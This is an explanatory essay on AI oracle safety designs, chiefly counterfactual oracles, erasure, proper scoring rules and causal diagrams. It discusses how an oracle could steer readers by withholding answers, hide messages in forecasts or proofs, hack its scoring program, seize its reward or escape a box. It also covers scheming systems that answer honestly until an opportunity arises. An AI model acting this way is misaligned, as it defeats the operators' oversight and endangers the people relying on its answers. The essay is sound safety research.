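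The verifier asks the copy to sum over only $c$ and $d$, leaving $b$ as an unknown. The correct result is $b$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The copy needs two values that add up to 0, so it has to send a different straight line. Two different lines cross at most once. The verifier picks a random value for $b$ out of about a billion and asks the copy to justify its line at that point. Unless the lines cross there, the copy has another false total to defend, this time over $c$ and $d$. After two more rounds, nothing is left to add up, so the verifier works out the last value itself and catches the lie. The copy's chance of escaping detection is about three in a billion.

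All of this takes place inside the box, and only the verdict comes out. Each step of the search now ends with a proven "yes", a proven "no" or no result. The operators can ask for the first of the shortest solutions and, if they get an answer, know that it is the right one. The only thing they still have to assume about the copies' goals is that the copies want to answer. Every answer that comes out would then be the only one permitted, which is how Heitzig proposed to remove an oracle's choice.

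The theorem does not guarantee that any real oracle could do the work. An honest copy in the example adds up eight terms. A solution of 1,000 digits would require $2^{1000}$ terms, a 302-digit number and too many for any machine to add one at a time. Some problems have a structure that makes the sum much shorter. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* leaves open how much extra work the prover would need to do, and the only limit it can cite is on the prover's memory, which rules out very little. If the work is too hard, even a perfectly honest oracle will give the operators no answers.

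### Silence as a way to steer

An oracle that can't lie or choose between solutions can still choose which questions to answer. Suppose an energy ministry asks for a battery, a solar cell and a reactor, each to a specification exact enough to determine the design. The oracle could design all three but returns only the reactor. The ministry then builds reactors because that is the only design it has.

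The 2022 essay calls this a potentially fatal obstacle and suggests two remedies. One is to run different AIs on problems of varying difficulty. If a system solves hard problems but fails at an easier one, it may be holding back. The operators need to know which problems are hard, but they can't be very sure of that when no human has solved any of them.

The other remedy is to decide beforehand which question will follow each possible result. The operators can then count the possible patterns of answers and silences, as Dwork and colleagues did for yes-or-no answers, although the choice remains. If they stop for good at the first silence, 20 questions allow only 21 patterns, and the bound on the chance of harm is $21p$, where $p$ now applies to whole patterns. But a single honest failure to answer then ends the project. According to the essay, people may also be unable to write a useful plan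 in advance if they don't already know how to reach their goal.

### Which problems people can specify

The simplest design of this kind returns one bit indicating whether the oracle has proved a given theorem. Arbital, a website about AI safety, calls it a ZF provability oracle, after the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms on which most of mathematics rests. Its critics accept that it might well be safe but say it is useless. They argue that AI safety researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need and spend most of their effort working out what to prove. An oracle that suggested theorems would be more helpful, but it would also have far more opportunity to influence the researchers.

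*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* answers that people can specify many designs mathematically, and that an oracle with interactive proofs can return the whole design. Its standard for usefulness is very high. It asks whether an answer would make possible a pivotal act, meaning one that stops everybody else from building a dangerous AI. Its own assessments are cautious:

| What the operators ask for | Is it possible? | Would it be pivotal? |
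|---|---|---|
| Proofs, software and hardware designs, security flaws, broken codes | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Molecular machines | Unclear | Clearly |
| Better components for AI systems | Probably | No |
| AI systems that people can interpret | Unclear | Maybe |

The most achievable items are also useful to people who want money or power, and the essay warns that news of such an oracle would probably attract more investment in AI capabilities. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky making a related point after the proof, that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If he is right, oracles will be strongest on the problems that suit a checker. But a filter can't stop readers from asking for a more powerful AI and building it.

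The reply's weak point is the specification. Suppose engineers ask for the shortest program that takes a list of numbers and returns a list in ascending order. The correct answer is a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list counts as in order. The engineers forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A search that starts with the shortest solution is especially likely to find gaps like this, even if the oracle is perfectly honest.

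A specification for sorting needs only one more requirement, but one for a molecular machine would have to cover everything it might do in a river or somebody's lungs. The essay's author says they can't judge how hard that would be, or how much design work the oracle would save.

Formal methods are getting faster to use. Sarma and Hay wrote in the 2010s that people used proof assistants, programs for building and checking formal proofs, mainly for critical software and hardware because the work was so laborious. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that putting it into checkable form by hand would have taken about 132,800 hours. OpenAI verified it in Lean in 17 hours, nearly 8,000 times faster. The same article suggests using formal proof to check that a company's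 security policies are consistent. A person would still have to read the formal policies and decide whether they express what the company wants.

### What one bit about the Riemann hypothesis would have been worth

Christiano used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of a problem for the filter, and critics of the provability oracle often mention it too. Alpöge's proof therefore makes it possible to compare a bare "found" with a full proof.

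He published about 17.4 million lines of Lean code and no paper in ordinary language. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If Claude had been working behind Christiano's filter, only the verdict on the proof would have been released.

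That verdict would have been very useful to number theorists. Yates says they had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". A single trusted bit would have removed the "if" from all of them. He doubts that the proof will change many people's lives soon, so the general public would have lost very little because of the filter. Neither the verdict nor the proof does anything to stop people from building dangerous AI, which was the critics' complaint. Removing the filter would not have fixed this, because the problem is the question.

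Mathematicians would have lost much more if a filter had discarded the code. According to Jay, the final argument needs only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library, and others can use these tools for other theorems. Later work also depended on having the code. Within days, Anthropic researchers and Claude produced the 76,000-line version, which an ordinary computer can check in an hour or two, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since written an outline of the shorter proof and a longer guide to the original.

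People can read the code without understanding it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight, and that this one does not. If they are right, the release was at first hardly more informative than a verdict of "found". But mathematicians can study a difficult text for years, and studying earlier proofs has been worthwhile. A commenter under Christiano's essay pointed out that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also brought major progress on a much broader conjecture, which mathematicians proved in full a few years later.

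The published code also shows how much freedom a checker leaves. The original code is more than 200 times as long as the compact version, and both pass. Alpöge had said that a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore reports that Alpöge later called this a joke, gave the real figure as 60,000, and admitted making the proof as long as he could because he finds big numbers funny. A hostile oracle could have used the same freedom to include messages to its readers.

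A few more bits would have let mathematicians learn more about the proof without seeing any of it. After a "found", the operators could have asked whether there was a proof of under a million lines, then under 100,000. From each further "found", mathematicians would have learned that a proof of manageable length existed.

Such hints are far less useful in engineering, because knowing that a vaccine exists is not enough to make one. Engineers need the whole design, so they would have to rely on copies of the oracle that refuse to make sacrifices for each other, or on interactive proofs, which may be too hard for any real oracle to carry out.

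## The counterfactual oracle: rewarded only when its answer is unread

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can earn a reward only in rounds where nobody reads its answer. This rule is meant to make the oracle safe, so it can return a whole answer instead of a one-bit verdict.

### One round, step by step

Suppose an investor wants to know what profit a company will make next quarter. A round with a counterfactual oracle goes like this:

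1. The investor submits the question and names the source of the correct figure, such as the company's published accounts.
2. The oracle writes its answer, which goes into sealed storage.
3. A random device decides whether this round is an erasure. The chance is small, say 1%, and the oracle can't predict the result.
4. If it is an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. A program waits for the accounts, compares the profit with the answer and gives the oracle a reward that depends on the gap. The episode then ends.
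5. If it is not an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down, which ends the episode. Only then does the investor read the answer.

In the last step, the oracle must stop running before the investor reads the answer. Otherwise, the answer could lead to the oracle's release in time for it to collect a higher reward.

The random draw could also come before the oracle answers, as long as the oracle doesn't learn the result. An oracle that knew it was in an ordinary round would have no reason to answer well, because its reward would be zero whatever it wrote.

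For the investor, the direct cost is that about one question in a hundred goes unanswered.

### Scoring rules that reward the true expectation

The program in step 4 needs a formula for the reward. Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer and $S(F, o)$ the score. A scoring rule is proper if the expected score is highest when $o = \mathbb{E}[F]$, the expected value of $F$.

The most familiar example is squared error, where the score is $-(F-o)^2$. Suppose the company has a 60% chance of making no profit and a 40% chance of making 10 million. The expected profit is 4 million. If the oracle answers 4, its expected penalty is $0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 36 = 24$. The penalty is 25 if it answers 5, and 40 if it answers 0. In general,

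$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F-o)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(F) + \big(\mathbb{E}[F] - o\big)^2.$$

The variance is the part of the penalty that comes from real uncertainty about the company, and no answer can reduce it as long as the answer doesn't affect $F$. The other term is zero only when the oracle reports the true expectation.

A reasonable-looking rule can fail this test. If the penalty were the size of the gap, the average penalty would be 4.8 for answering 4 and only 4 for answering 0. The oracle would then forecast zero profit, and its answer would not reflect the 40% chance of a good result.

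Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for making proper rules. Take any smooth function $g$ that is strictly convex, meaning that its graph always curves upwards, and set

$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\,g'(o).$$

This is the height at $F$ of the tangent to $g$ at $o$. The expected score is therefore the height of that tangent at $\mathbb{E}[F]$. A convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch it, so the oracle gets the highest expected score by answering $o = \mathbb{E}[F]$.

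With $g(o) = o^2$, the recipe gives $F^2 - (F-o)^2$, which is $F^2$ minus the squared error. The $F^2$ term doesn't change the best answer if the oracle can't affect $F$, but it makes a big difference if people read the answer and react. Under squared error, the startup founder's oracle had the same expected penalty for its 10% and 90% forecasts, each of which came true once announced. With $F^2$ added, the 90% forecast has an expected score of 0.81 and the 10% forecast only 0.01. The two rules favor the same answer when nobody reads it, but they could lead to opposite advice when the oracle is scored on answers the founder has read.

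### Why the best answer ignores its readers

Erasure removes this problem by making sure that the scored answer has no readers. Let $E$ be the erasure event, and let $I_E$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle's reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o).$$

Since the reward is zero in every other round, the expected reward for an answer $o$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\big[S(F, o) \mid E, o\big].$$

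The random device sets $P(E)$, and the answer can't change it. Multiplying every answer's expected score by the same positive number doesn't change which answer comes out on top, so the oracle can ignore $P(E)$ when it compares answers. In an erasure nobody reads the answer, so the answer can't affect $F$ either. The oracle is then forecasting a quantity it has no influence over, and because the scoring rule is proper, its best answer is

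$$o^* = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E].$$

This is the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody has read the forecast. The design is called counterfactual because people do read the forecast in about 99% of rounds.

The same reasoning applies to $e$, the output that leads to the oracle's release in Armstrong and O'Rourke's release model. If somebody reads $e$, it may still work, but by then the oracle has received a reward of zero and the operators have shut it down. If an erasure occurs, the program scores $e$ like any other forecast. For example, if $e$ is a forecast of 9 for a company whose expected profit is 6, it adds 9 to the expected penalty in an erasure, or 0.09 on average if one round in a hundred is an erasure. Writing $e$ therefore slightly lowers the oracle's expected reward and gains it nothing.

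A perfect maximiser would avoid $e$ no matter how rare erasures were. But with one erasure in a million rounds, the expected loss from writing $e$ would be only 0.000009, and an oracle that misjudged its incentives even slightly might not respond to such a small loss. The proof also assumes that the oracle values nothing outside the episode and can't tamper with the scoring.

### Asking for more than one number

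One erasure can cover many questions. If the oracle answers $m$ of them in a round, the program adds up the separate scores:

$$R = I_E \sum_{j=1}^{m} S(F_j, o_j).$$

The investor could ask for the monthly sales of 26 companies over the next year, and the oracle would return 312 figures. A low-bandwidth oracle could not safely return that many, because they could encode a long message. The counterfactual oracle would lose reward if it altered any figure to encode a message.

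Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to ask the oracle for the most likely result and its probability. The oracle names a result $x$ and a probability $o$, and the program uses a rule $S_g$ to score $o$ by whether $x$ happens. The function $g$ must now be increasing as well as convex. For any $x$ it names, the oracle maximizes its expected score by giving the true probability $P(x)$, which yields $g(P(x))$. Because $g$ is increasing, that score is highest when $x$ is the most likely result.

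Suppose three candidates in an election have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. With $g(o) = o^2$, naming them gives expected scores of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so the oracle names the favourite. Plain squared error would give expected penalties of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, so the oracle would name the candidate least likely to win, whose result is the most certain. The $F^2$ term matters again, even though nobody has read the answer, because the oracle's choice of candidate determines which event $F$ refers to.

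### An experiment with 26 fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to show the difference between forecasting a world where no one reads the forecast and forecasting the real one. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units. Given one of 26 fictional companies, it forecast that company's profit.

If nobody saw the forecast, company number $i$ made a profit of $26 - i$, so the profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If people did see it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became

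$$0.7\,b + 0.6\,o,$$

where $b$ is the profit the company would have made with no forecast and $o$ is the forecast. The network learned only from erased rounds.

The network's error fell to zero in rounds where nobody read the forecast, but not in rounds where people did. For the company with a baseline profit of 6, the trained network forecasts 6, which is correct if nobody reads it. If people read it, the profit is $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. The gap is always 30% of the baseline. If all 26 companies come up equally often, a network that has learned every baseline perfectly still has a mean squared error of about 19.1 on the answers people read.

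A predictor scored on read answers would behave differently. Having forecast 6 and seen 7.8, it would raise its forecast to 7.8. The profit would then be 8.88, and the next forecast would lead to a profit of about 9.53. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap, and the forecasts settle at 10.5, because

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5.$$

This predictor ends up perfectly accurate, and its forecasts raise the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle's forecasts raise profit by 30% but are wrong about what the profit will be. Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because an answer, once read, describes a world that the reader is not in.

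The experiment confirms that training on erased rounds teaches a network the baseline. It is weak evidence about manipulation, because the network was far too simple to plan. Each company also had only one forecast that would come true when announced, so even a predictor scored on read answers could not have manipulated the outcome by choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Motive and means in a causal diagram

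The same argument can be drawn as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special shapes mark the system's decision and the reward it tries to maximise. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, prove a rule for reading incentives off such a diagram. Once any arrows that bring the system information it has no use for are deleted, the system can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward.

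In the diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and react. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer proves correct. The system therefore has both an incentive and a way to influence the world. Everitt and his co-authors give the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system earns its reward.

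A counterfactual oracle needs two diagrams. They call them "read mode" and "reward mode", and a biased coin decides which one applies:

| | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question-answering system | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | No | Yes |

When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads to the reward and the oracle has no motive to influence the world. When an erasure occurs, the oracle has that motive, but nobody reads its answer. The oracle must choose one answer without knowing which diagram applies. Since all answers are equally good in the first diagram, the best answer overall is the one that is best in the second.

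A single diagram of both modes would hide the fact that the answer's effect on the world and the world's effect on the reward never occur in the same round. An arrow means that one thing can affect another in at least some circumstances, so the combined diagram would show a full chain from the answer through the world to the reward.

Under this rule, the absence of a chain proves that the system has no incentive, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. A chain shows only that some probabilities and rewards would create an incentive. The argument for the oracle's safety relies on the more conclusive result, since it depends on missing arrows, but the proof can't show whether the designers forgot to draw one.

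*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses a twin network, a single diagram containing two copies of the world. The copies share background conditions, such as the economy and the quality of the company's products. In the actual copy people read the answer, and in the counterfactual copy they don't. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy. For the company with a baseline of 6, the actual profit may be 7.8, but the oracle is scored by comparing its answer with 6.

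The twin network describes the goal but not how to reach it, because nobody can observe the 6 in a round where people have read the forecast. Erasures solve this by occasionally preventing anyone from reading the forecast, so that the counterfactual actually happens. The program can then measure the profit in those rounds and use it for scoring.

### Putting the erasure inside a model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the oracle's calculations. The oracle first learns a model of the real world from its records. A program then copies the model and makes one change, so that the people in the copy always see a blank screen. The oracle looks for the answer that would score best as a prediction of what happens in the copy, and shows it to people in the real world.

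The people in the copy never see the answer, so making a self-fulfilling prediction doesn't increase the oracle's reward there. Readers also get an answer in every real round, because none of those answers has to be erased.

The oracle must predict what people do after seeing a blank screen, but its records contain no such case. In the example of the 26 companies, a model trained only on read forecasts could learn that one company's profit is always 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast. If it treated a blank screen as a forecast of zero, it would predict a profit of 4.2. The true profit with no forecast is 6, and the records would not have revealed the mistake.

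Holtman notes that Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures solve this problem, and reinterprets them as exploration, the occasional actions a learning system takes to find out their effects. He also suggests a source of data that doesn't require withholding answers from readers. People ask an oracle many different questions, and an answer about next year's wheat harvest reveals nothing about a software company's profits. For a question about those profits, people who read only the wheat answer can therefore be treated as if they had seen a blank screen. This should work for unrelated subjects, but less well where one answer gives a clue to another.

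A questioner can also ask the system how likely an event is, assuming that somebody deletes its answer immediately. Bengio and colleagues suggested this safeguard for Scientist AI in 2025, but warned that the assumption must be consistent with what the system already knows, because otherwise any probability might seem valid.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises a related problem with its proposal to have a model simulate a world where nobody sees the model's predictions. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened in that world. If it concludes that a war has closed the investor's office, its profit forecast will be useless. A real erasure has a harmless explanation, because a random device caused it.

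Some newer work accounts for the effect of people reading the answer. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) credit the oracle literature for the idea of asking, during training, how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer $q$. They repeat the question for different values of $q$. For the company with a baseline of 6, accurate replies would be 7.8 if $q$ is 6 and 10.5 if $q$ is 10.5. The system isn't choosing a forecast when it makes these estimates, so it has nothing to gain by steering the company. The method still needs reliable estimates for answers that the system never gives, which they describe as an open problem.

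Another way to stop a forecast from affecting its own target is to make it conditional on what the readers do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses a simplified example about Covid-19. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, because a high forecast leads to few infections and a low forecast leads to many. A pair of forecasts, "many without distancing, few with it", is right whatever the officials do. A counterfactual oracle would instead forecast what happens if the officials don't see its answer. If they would not impose distancing in that case, it would predict many infections, and the officials would prevent them by acting on the warning.

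### Supervised learning on randomly chosen episodes

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes the counterfactual oracle as a form of supervised learning, a common machine-learning method. In supervised learning, a system produces an output, a program compares it with a correct answer called a label, and the training procedure adjusts the system to reduce the difference. When the oracle's answer is erased, that round becomes a training example.

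Wei Dai adds three conditions. The system's output must not influence whoever or whatever produces the label, although they may see the question. Training must continue while the system is in use, so that it can adapt as the world changes. And the training rounds must be chosen at random.

An image classifier usually meets the condition about labels without anyone trying. If somebody labelled a photograph "cat" last year, the classifier's output today can't change that label. When an oracle forecasts a company's profits, the label arrives after people may have read the forecast, so the forecast can affect it. Training on every past forecast would move the prediction from 6 to 7.8 and on towards 10.5, while training only on erased rounds would keep it at 6.

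Training once on records from before anyone read the system's forecasts would also keep the labels independent. But those records would gradually go out of date, so Wei Dai includes continued training. He warns that the system might still perform very badly, perhaps even harmfully, while it adjusts to a change. He also thinks it is wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to describe their designs as "both safe and useful", partly because training may produce a system that pursues something other than low error in the current round.

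Paul Christiano had already described a similar arrangement, which he called "counterfactual oversight". His Arbital essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* starts from the usual practice of collecting labelled data, training a system and then putting it to use. Problems commonly arise because the world changes after training, or because the system learns a pattern that held in the training data only by coincidence. Christiano proposes labelling a random sample of the cases the system meets in actual use, choosing each case only after the system has responded to it.

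If the system can't predict the choice, its training cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them should behave well in general. Random tax audits work similarly, since a taxpayer who can't tell which returns the inspectors will open has to be careful with all of them.

The guarantee is about typical behaviour and doesn't rule out a rare bad answer. If the developers check 1% of answers, a system that gives 500 bad ones has less than a 1% chance of avoiding every check, but a system that gives only one has a 99% chance.

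The two proposals differ mainly in where the correct answer comes from. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's program it comes from an event in the world, while in Christiano's scheme it can come from a person's judgement. For example, an email assistant could ask its owner how to handle one message in a hundred, without revealing its own plan, and learn from the reply. It would handle the other 99 by predicting what the owner would have told it. The owner's replies arrive within minutes, whereas the investor's oracle has to wait for the accounts.

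Christiano considers his scheme excessive for most purposes and would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographically secure random numbers to choose their training cases. He values it as an extreme case that shows whether supervised learning could work for very powerful systems. Researchers might well need such numbers for a superintelligent oracle, because if it could predict which rounds would be erased, it could answer honestly in those and write anything in the others.

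## The assumptions behind the counterfactual guarantee

Unpredictable erasures are one of six assumptions behind the safety argument for counterfactual oracles:

1. The oracle can neither predict nor affect the random draw.
2. It can't manipulate the program that scores its answers.
3. It cares only about its score in the current episode.
4. During an erasure, readers don't get the same information some other way.
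5. The source of the correct answer stays in honest hands.
6. Oracles don't cooperate with each other.

If any one of these assumptions fails, the consequences can be serious, because the design removes the oracle's reason to choose a harmful answer without restricting what it can write. A counterfactual oracle that regains a reason to do harm can use any text it is able to write, whereas one bad entry in a list of 32 answers exposes readers only to that entry.

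### The random draw

A physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, would give the unpredictable draw that Christiano's Arbital essay requires, if the operators consult it only after the answer is in sealed storage. An ordinary random-number program might not, because an oracle that worked out the program's starting value could calculate every later draw.

The operators may be a bigger weakness than the device. Suppose a hospital asks about a dangerous outbreak and the draw selects the answer for erasure. The staff will want to read it anyway. If they always overrule the draw for urgent questions, the oracle is never rewarded for answering them, and an oracle that can recognise an urgent question has no incentive to answer it well. To preserve that incentive, the hospital has to accept losing one urgent answer in a hundred.

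If the oracle can affect the draw, its incentives depend on the scoring rule. Under squared error, the best possible score is zero, the same as the reward for an ordinary round. For the company with a 40% chance of making 10 million, even the best forecast has an expected penalty of 24 if an erasure occurs, so the oracle would gain by preventing erasures. Under a rule that gives positive scores, it would gain by causing erasures.

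Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes an AI that cares about the reward it will actually receive from one that cares about the reward it would receive if its developers selected the episode for scoring. Only the first kind has a reason to interfere with the selection. Carlsmith thinks training makes this kind less likely if interfering reduces its reward, but training would not correct interference that doesn't reduce its reward.

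### The scoring program

Wei Dai originally argued that an oracle could not manipulate a program that only measures the distance between two numbers. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which the oracle might be able to affect. He wrote that making the program hard to hack is boxing again, with a system inside that is still "looking for ways to hurt you". Wei Dai asked whether the risk was at least much smaller than when people read the answer before scoring it. It probably is, since such a program is much harder to manipulate than a person.

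Paul Christiano replied that the question was really about training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers, called parameters, in the direction that reduces its error. He did not expect this to favour hacking. Wei Dai pointed out that training could produce a system that tries to get close to the correct figure or one that tries to make the program report a small error. The two behave identically until there is a chance to hack the program, so developers can't tell from training scores which one they have.

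Wei Dai soon saw a problem even with the system that aims at the correct figure, because it could break out of its box and change that figure, for instance by altering the company's accounts. The developers would need a system that minimises its true error while acting as if it could not influence the correct answer. He called this a "rather unnatural kind of agent" and added a note to his essay saying he had changed his mind about whether the scoring was secure.

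### What training produces

Wei Dai lists inner alignment, the task of making a trained system pursue what the program scores, among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved.

A system with a long-term aim might answer honestly just to stop training from changing that aim. *Scheming AIs* compares such a system to an employee whose brain is connected to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make them a better engineer. If the employee would rather compose music, they might work as hard as they can so that the machine doesn't change their love of music. An oracle like this could score perfectly in every erasure for years and then give one harmful answer, which people would almost certainly read.

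Training methods differ in how strongly they encourage such aims. Ofer, a commenter under Wei Dai's essay, imagined a method that leaves a system unchanged if it succeeds in a round and replaces all its parameters with random ones if it fails. Each update depends only on the current round, but a system lasts only if it keeps succeeding. This favours systems that use their answers to make later questions easier. A system that succeeds in 90% of rounds has about a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 rounds, while one that has made every question easy enough to succeed every time lasts indefinitely.

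Ofer later agreed that this argument does not apply to gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the error in the round just scored, even if later rounds become harder. He thought it still applied to evolutionary methods, which copy successful systems and discard the rest.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the difference. In one test, a program forecast two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best forecast was zero for each. But if it forecast more than 0.5 for one, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. Forecasting that high added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but made the next round easier. Programs trained by plain gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once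 and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, programs often gave up accuracy in the current round to make the next one easier, although the scoring rule had not changed.

In another test, a program could "defect", which always gave it an extra 0.5 points in the current round, or "cooperate", which gave it an extra point in the next. Krueger and colleagues trained the program with Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward for each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. The program still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, or defected after defecting, which lost 0.5. It therefore estimated a higher average reward for cooperating, even though defecting always earned more in the current round.

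Moving the programs between copies of the environment greatly reduced the problem in both tests, because a program that made a sacrifice no longer benefited from it. The same remedy did not work well in a simulation of a news recommendation service.

These programs were tiny, but the same problem could arise when developers choose between oracles. A company that runs ten oracles for a year and keeps the one with the best record is selecting for performance across episodes, even if it trains each oracle on single episodes. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, calls such selection an outer loop and thinks it may often be much weaker than gradient descent.

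Gradient descent can also produce long-term aims without directly rewarding them. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, suggested that systems with such aims may be simpler, and so easier for training to find. Wei Dai replied that gradient descent should keep reducing an oracle's concern for later episodes, because that concern raises its error in the current one. This is a good reason to doubt that training would produce an oracle that sacrifices accuracy in scored rounds, but it does not apply to one that answers every scored question as well as it can while waiting for an opportunity. In Carlsmith's example, a system trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes might learn to want gold coins for all time, and could earn just as much reward as one that wanted them only for those ten minutes.

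Training also corrects mistakes slowly if it scores few answers. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* calculates that with feedback on 1% of decisions, a system makes 99 bad decisions on average before the one that gets corrected. That may be tolerable for slightly inaccurate sales forecasts, but even one message that persuades someone to release the oracle could be unacceptable.

Wei Dai raises a further problem, which he calls safe approximation. An oracle may have the right aim but lack the ability to achieve it. If asked what an expert would recommend after a year's thought, it may imitate the expert's reasoning well but get the expert's values slightly wrong. Readers would then receive skilful advice based on values that no human holds.

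### Other answers that reach readers

Erasing an answer achieves little if readers can get a similar one elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators never to put the same question to another oracle after an erasure. For example, the company makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast if people read one. If the investor will ask one backup oracle after an erasure, the backup's best forecast is still 6, but the original oracle's rises to about 7.8, because the investor will almost certainly read the backup's forecast and react to it when the original's is erased.

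If an investor keeps asking until an answer gets through, every oracle will forecast 10.5, because somebody always ends up reading a forecast. The design is supposed to avoid this kind of self-fulfilling forecast.

Rubi and Johannes expect operators to break this rule, since operators want answers to all their questions. Operators may not notice they are breaking it if they rephrase the question. An investor whose profit forecast is erased might ask about the dividend instead, and the answer would reveal much the same thing. The oracle could assume that every later answer will also be erased, but at a 1% erasure rate, five erasures in a row happen once in ten billion attempts. Armstrong points out that an oracle making this assumption would be predicting the behaviour of a very frustrated questioner.

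The same problem arises if several organisations own oracles. A commenter under Wei Dai's essay warned that independent oracles could learn from each other's published answers. Suppose two firms forecast the same company's profit, each with its own 1% draw, and investors react to the average of the forecasts they can read. When one firm's forecast is erased, the other's is almost always public, so each oracle learns from profits that the other has already influenced. If both settle on the same forecast $o$, it must satisfy

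$$o = 0.99\,(4.2 + 0.6\,o) + 0.01 \times 6,$$

which gives about 10.4. Erasures have almost no effect, even though both firms followed the rules. If the firms share a single random draw, both forecasts disappear at once and the answer returns to 6. But rival firms would have to agree to this, and so would any other forecaster whose predictions investors trust.

A comment under *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a stranger case, in which one oracle predicts share prices and the other crop yields. Each predicts a world without its own answer but with the other's. Suppose the share forecast contains the code of a hostile AI, and somebody builds that AI. It could then take over farming and make the harvests spell out its own code, so a crop forecast containing that code would be accurate. The share forecast could be accurate for the same reason. This could happen even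 if both oracles were designed only to be accurate. However, the comment does not explain why the oracles would arrive at this pair of forecasts instead of a harmless pair.

The commenter suggested that each oracle should answer as if every computation like its own returned nothing, which would also cover the case of the two firms. Rubi and Johannes agree that an oracle would have to answer as if oracles did not and could not exist, but say nobody knows how to train one that does.

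### Who controls the correct answer

Even if the scoring program works perfectly, it may compare the oracle's answer with a false figure. Wei Dai calls one version of this problem "reward takeover". The oracle may predict that a hostile AI or government will control its reward by the time the program scores its answer. It would then give whatever answer that agent will reward. Since the oracle doesn't know whether an erasure will occur, it would give the same answer even when people will read it.

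A proper scoring rule makes it possible to work out how far such an agent could move a forecast. Let $\mu$ be the expected profit if the accounts are honest, $q$ the probability that the agent will control them and $f$ the figure it would publish. The oracle's best answer is

$$o^* = (1 - q)\,\mu + q f.$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 4 million dollars and $q$ is one in a million. An agent that would publish a profit of 1,004 million dollars raises the forecast by 1,000 dollars. With no limit on $f$, the agent can move the forecast by any amount, so long as the oracle expects it to publish the required figure, however absurd.

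The operators can prevent this by capping the figures. If the program treats anything above 20 million as 20 million and $q$ is one in 10,000, the agent can choose the forecast only within a range of 2,000 dollars. This hardly matters for one forecast, but suppose an investor asks for 312 sales figures to the nearest 100 dollars. The agent then has about 20 values to choose from for each figure, which gives it about 1,350 bits in total, enough to encode a short paragraph. If a trusted program rounds every forecast to the nearest 100,000 dollars, the agent can change only about six of the 312.

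An agent that can read the sealed answer before publishing the accounts can publish a matching figure if the oracle has helped it and a very different one if not. The operators should therefore keep the answer sealed until they have recorded the correct figure.

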